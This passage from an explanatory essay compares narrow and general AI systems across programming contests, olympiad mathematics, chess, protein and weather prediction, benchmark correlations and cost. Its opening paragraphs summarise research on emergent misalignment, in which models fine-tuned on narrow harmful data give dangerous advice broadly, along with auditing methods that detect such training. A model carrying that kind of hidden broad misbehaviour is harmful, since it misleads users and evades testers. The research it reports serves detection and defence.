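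Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) using harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. However, Betley and colleagues' model answered most questions normally, and a team at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse the effect.

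*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examined why the damage varies so much from question to question. The model's internal activity on a question before any fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. So the pattern depends partly on the original model, and engineers might be able to tell in advance which questions to worry about. The researchers also varied the training schedule to try to produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and they didn't find a convincing example.

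A company that tested such a model only on its own job could miss the change. For example, checking that a coding model's programs run would not reveal that the model now gives dangerous medical advice. Examining the model's internal activity may help. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning strongly biases this activity, and that researchers can use simple tools to infer from the bias what the fine-tuning was about. If an auditor discovered this way that a booking assistant had also been trained on insecure code, they would have reason to test it on much more than bookings.

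## Narrow and general systems compared on the same tasks

Premise 4 claims that at least some jobs need no general competence. If so, a narrow system should be able to match a general one at those jobs. Researchers have compared the two kinds of system on the same problems in several fields, with mixed results. General models have overtaken specialised ones in programming contests and matched them in olympiad mathematics. Narrow systems still lead in chess and Go, and no general system seriously competes with them at predicting protein structures or the weather.

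### What the bitter lesson claims

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues for "general methods that leverage computation", though people often cite the essay as a reason to expect general systems to win. He argues that when researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program, it improves quickly but soon levels off, while methods that can use more computation keep improving as computation gets cheaper. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

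A general method can produce a narrow system. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but its developers trained a separate network for each. They followed Sutton's advice, and each network could still play only one game. Sutton's argument gives a reason to expect learned systems to beat handwritten ones like Dendral, but no reason to expect that training a chess program on legal texts would improve its chess.

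Breadth can still help a method use more computation by giving it more training data. A language model has far more text to learn from if it trains on all subjects instead of one. A Go program doesn't get this benefit from breadth, because self-play already generates as many games as its developers have the computation to run.

### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares specialised and more general systems. OpenAI started with o1, a general language model trained to reason at length before answering, and trained it further on hard programming problems for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It called the result o1-ioi. Its engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The model wrote thousands of candidate programs, software grouped those that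 gave the same outputs on test inputs, and a scoring rule chose up to 50 per problem.

The later model o3 had no such procedure. The researchers took about 1,000 of its programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation.

| System | Specialisation | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | IOI 2024 score, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | None | 1,673 | not given |
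| o1-ioi | Extra programming training and a hand-designed selection procedure | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | No hand-designed procedure | 2,724 | 396 |

With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362 points, where a gold medal required about 360. The selection procedure helped, since 50 entries picked at random would have scored only 156 on average. But o3 had learned to do some of the same checking itself. When it couldn't easily verify a fast program, it often wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs.

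The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality. OpenAI trained o3 with significantly more computing power than o1 and on more recent data. It also tested o3 on the problems after the contest, although o3's training data ended before the contest took place. Specialisation clearly helped when the starting model was the same, since o1-ioi's rating was 541 points above o1's. A specialised version of o3 might have done better still. The result supports Sutton's point about hand-designed strategies, but it doesn't show that programming well requires knowledge of unrelated fields such as medicine.

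Hand-designed selection also returned the next year. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with a general model, gpt-oss-120b, by grouping and ranking its programs in much the same way (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*).

### Olympiad mathematics

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, a version of the general model Gemini scored 35 working in ordinary language, within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*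 that this version was given extra training in theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. It was therefore partly specialised, but a DeepMind researcher has said that a version without the olympiad material or instructions could reach the same score, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also announced a score of 35, but it marked its own model's work and did not enter the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

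Specialised systems did about as well. *Aristotle* (2025) describes one that reached gold-medal level on the same 2025 problems using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that on the 2025 Putnam, a contest for university students, one specialised prover solved 11 of the 12 problems and two others solved all 12.

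In 2026 Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu announced that their AI had scored full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved (The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026)). An investor reported full marks for four more systems, including the general model Kimi K3 and one from Axiom Math, a specialist start-up. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents, not the olympiad's judges, graded those four. If the scores are right, the contest has become too easy to show whether specialist or general systems are better.

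In the cleanest comparison, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026) trained two mathematics specialists from Nvidia's general model Nemotron 3 Ultra. One learned from worked proofs and checks that another language model had written. The other learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own proofs and being rewarded for good ones. The general model and the two specialists then each worked alone on 30 problems, with up to eight rounds of writing, checking and revising proofs. Three language models from other companies marked the final proofs out of a total of 210 points.

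| Model | Points from accepted proofs after one round | Final points | Wrong proofs it accepted as a checker | Correct proofs it rejected as a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 34 | 162 | 32% | 23% |
| Trained on worked proofs | 70 | 165 | 4.5% | 69% |
| Trained by reinforcement | 47 | 180 | 12% | 64% |

The specialists had a large early lead, but the general model had nearly caught up with one of them by the end. A bigger difference appeared when the models checked a separate set of 300 proofs. The specialists accepted far fewer wrong proofs, partly because they were stricter overall. Moshkov and colleagues prefer strict checkers because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one usually only delays it. When they required both specialists to approve a proof, only about 1% of the wrong proofs were accepted.

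They entered the 2026 olympiad using all three models together and scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff. But their checkers had given substantial credit to the proofs of Problems 3 and 6, and the official graders gave each of these only one point out of seven. The three outside language models later gave these proofs too much credit as well.

A prover that works in Lean largely avoids this kind of error, because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. Restricting the system to a formal language therefore makes it more reliable, provided that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. But the project as a whole still needs general competence. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof's developers used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean for training.

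### Where narrow systems still lead

In chess, specialisation still makes a large difference. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents Queen, a language model trained for chess. Its rating was more than 600 points above that of OpenAI's Sol and more than 450 above that of Google's Gemini, both of which had high reasoning effort switched on. Chess ratings predict results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, counting a draw as half a win,

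1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points. A lead of 600 points implies a score of about 97%.

Queen's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 over seven rounds of training on the results of search, but it still trailed Leela, a neural network that plays chess without using language. Queen's developers attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words. A chess teacher might still prefer Queen because Leela can't explain its moves.

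General models have improved at chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest model tested, OpenAI's o3 on a low setting, reached a rating of about 758, only slightly above an average player. That study and Queen's use different rating scales, so their ratings can't be compared directly, but Sol and Gemini are clearly much stronger than o3 was in that test, though still far weaker than the best engines.

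Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced a series of games between language models, said that the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". The 2026 chess results fit that prediction. The evidence for Go is less direct because nobody appears to have published a 2026 match between KataGo and a general language model.

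Narrow and general systems have not been compared in this way on protein structure or weather either. The leading systems in the 2026 studies of these fields, such as AlphaFold 3 and WeatherNext 2, are specialised, and those studies compared them with other specialised systems or with physics-based programs. One reason is the form of the output. GraphCast, for example, forecasts 227 quantities at each point on a grid of 721 by 1,440, or about 236 million numbers for every six hours of weather. A language model would take far too long to write these out as text. It can instead run a weather model and explain the forecast, but then the narrow system makes the prediction.

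### What the fields have in common

Narrow systems do best where developers can get plenty of examples from the field itself, a computer can score each answer, and the task needs little language or background knowledge.

| Field | Supply of examples | How to score an answer | Need for language and background knowledge | Position at the latest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Unlimited, from self-play | Who won | None | Narrow systems lead |
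| Protein structure | Large archive of experiments | Distance from the measured structure | Little | No general rival |
| Weather | Decades of records | Difference from the actual weather | Little | No general rival |
| Olympiad mathematics | Many problems, with proofs that computers can generate | Proof checker or human graders | Some | Roughly level |
| Programming contests | Many problems with tests | Whether the program passes | Some | General models lead, sometimes with hand-designed selection |

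Narrow systems lead in games because games are easy to simulate, but simulation isn't essential, since protein and weather models learn mostly from recorded data. As in Chollet's account of skill, enough examples can substitute for an ability to learn quickly. An automatic score lets developers use millions of examples without paying people to mark them.

Mathematics falls between games and customer service because engineers can choose how much language the system has to handle. Once someone has translated a problem into Lean, proving it is rather like playing a game with fixed rules and a definite result. Customer service can't be translated this way, because much of an airline agent's work is finding out what the customer wants, and the booking software can't check whether the agent has understood.

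The pattern is based on known results from only a few fields, so it's a reasonable guess about other fields, not a tested law. Driving doesn't fit it neatly. Waymo's cars have plenty of recorded miles, but no simple score captures good driving, and a driver occasionally needs background knowledge to make sense of a strange scene. Waymo's service is still narrow, though its researchers have also tried building on a general model. In 2024 they described EMMA, an experimental system based on Gemini that produces the car's planned path as text.

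EMMA, o1-ioi and the Nemotron specialists are narrow in purpose but began as general models. They show that extra training for one job can be worthwhile. Like the confined language-model agents, however, they don't support premise 4 the way AlphaZero does.

### Why language models' scores rise together

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. This might suggest that a single general ability explains all the scores, in which case nobody could build a model that is strong at mathematics without also making it strong at programming.

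Epoch AI, a research organisation, used rank correlations to measure how similarly different tests rank AI models. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and around 0 if the order on one doesn't help predict the order on the other. Across 17 tests, the median correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

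Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a larger collection of scores. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then another that accounts for as much as possible of what remains. The main component accounted for about half the variation, and all of its large weights were positive. In people, the main component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, and psychologists have argued for a century about whether that component reflects a single mental capacity or many that overlap.

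Epoch AI's next component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Claude models from Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents, were at the high end.

Other studies have found somewhat different structures. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a few components could summarise the scores of roughly 100 public language models. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one 2023 study that found three factors and another that found only one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked scores on four tests over time. A single component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began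 training models to reason. The later group contained only four models, so the drop may be due to which models had scores available.

All these correlations could arise even if the abilities were separate. Suppose a model's score in a subject starts at 50 and rises ten points each time the training data on that subject doubles, and data on one subject never improves its score in another. Three companies train models on both mathematics and law.

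| Company | Units of mathematics data | Units of law data | Mathematics score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 70 | 70 |

The two scores match perfectly, and a single component accounts for all of the variation, but only because each of the three companies chose to divide its units equally between the two subjects. A fourth company could put eight units into mathematics and none into law, and its model would be the best of the four at mathematics but have no knowledge of law.

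Real developers behave rather like companies A, B and C. They train each large model on text about nearly everything and usually spend extra money on improving the whole model. A collection that spans many years will also show high correlations whatever the tests measure, because a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. Krakauer adds that the models train on overlapping data and that companies work to raise their scores on well-known tests. The collections also leave out systems like KataGo and AlphaFold, which excel at one task and would score nothing on nearly all of the tests.

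Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, developers can only raise or lower one underlying ability that governs everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, which developers do because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

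Researchers need to change one ability and see what happens to the others to tell the worlds apart. The filtering experiments did this by removing knowledge of a subject from a model while leaving most of its other abilities intact. Chess gives weaker evidence of the same kind. If one ability governed everything, Sol and Gemini should have played as well as Queen without special training. But neither result rules out a shared reasoning ability that helps with both programming and mathematics, and Michaud's counting experiment showed that some abilities depend on others.

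### Cost and competition

Companies may choose general models even for jobs that don't need them, because one general model can cost less than many narrow ones. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and can do 10,000 kinds of job, while a narrow model for any one of those jobs costs $2 million. Narrow models for all 10,000 jobs would cost $20 billion, 20 times as much as the general model. A customer with an unusual job can also use the general model without waiting for anyone to collect data.

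Running costs can reverse this. If a job comes up a billion times a year, and each use costs one cent with the general model and a hundredth of a cent with the narrow one, the narrow model saves $9.9 million a year and pays for itself in under three months. The difference in running costs can be large. Moshkov and colleagues' system used about 4,800 hours of processor time on six olympiad problems, while Stockfish plays superhuman chess on an ordinary phone. So narrow models make the most sense for common, stable jobs, and general models for the many jobs too rare or changeable to justify their own system.

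Competition, like training costs, favors general models. The announcement of Gemini 3 listed results on 19 tests, and a company whose model did well on only one would look weak by comparison. The aim of building general models also affects which problems developers work on. OpenAI declined an invitation to a Lean version of the 2025 mathematical olympiad because it was focusing on "general reasoning in natural language", according to its researcher Noam Brown, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

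A specialist can also become outdated quickly. OpenAI published o3's programming scores about five months after o1-ioi competed, and by then the months of work on o1-ioi's selection procedure were of little use. A company that expects this may prefer to wait for the next general model. It could also specialise that new model, as Nvidia did in mathematics, where the specialised version performed better than the original.

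None of these reasons counts against premise 4. An airline that uses a general model because it's cheap to set up hasn't shown that bookings require one. If Epoch AI's contingent world is roughly right, general models will keep improving at a job only while somebody pays for training that covers it. Jobs with many customers will attract that funding. For a job with few customers, such as reading one laboratory's unusual instrument, the laboratory may have to collect the examples itself, and a small narrow model may be all it needs.
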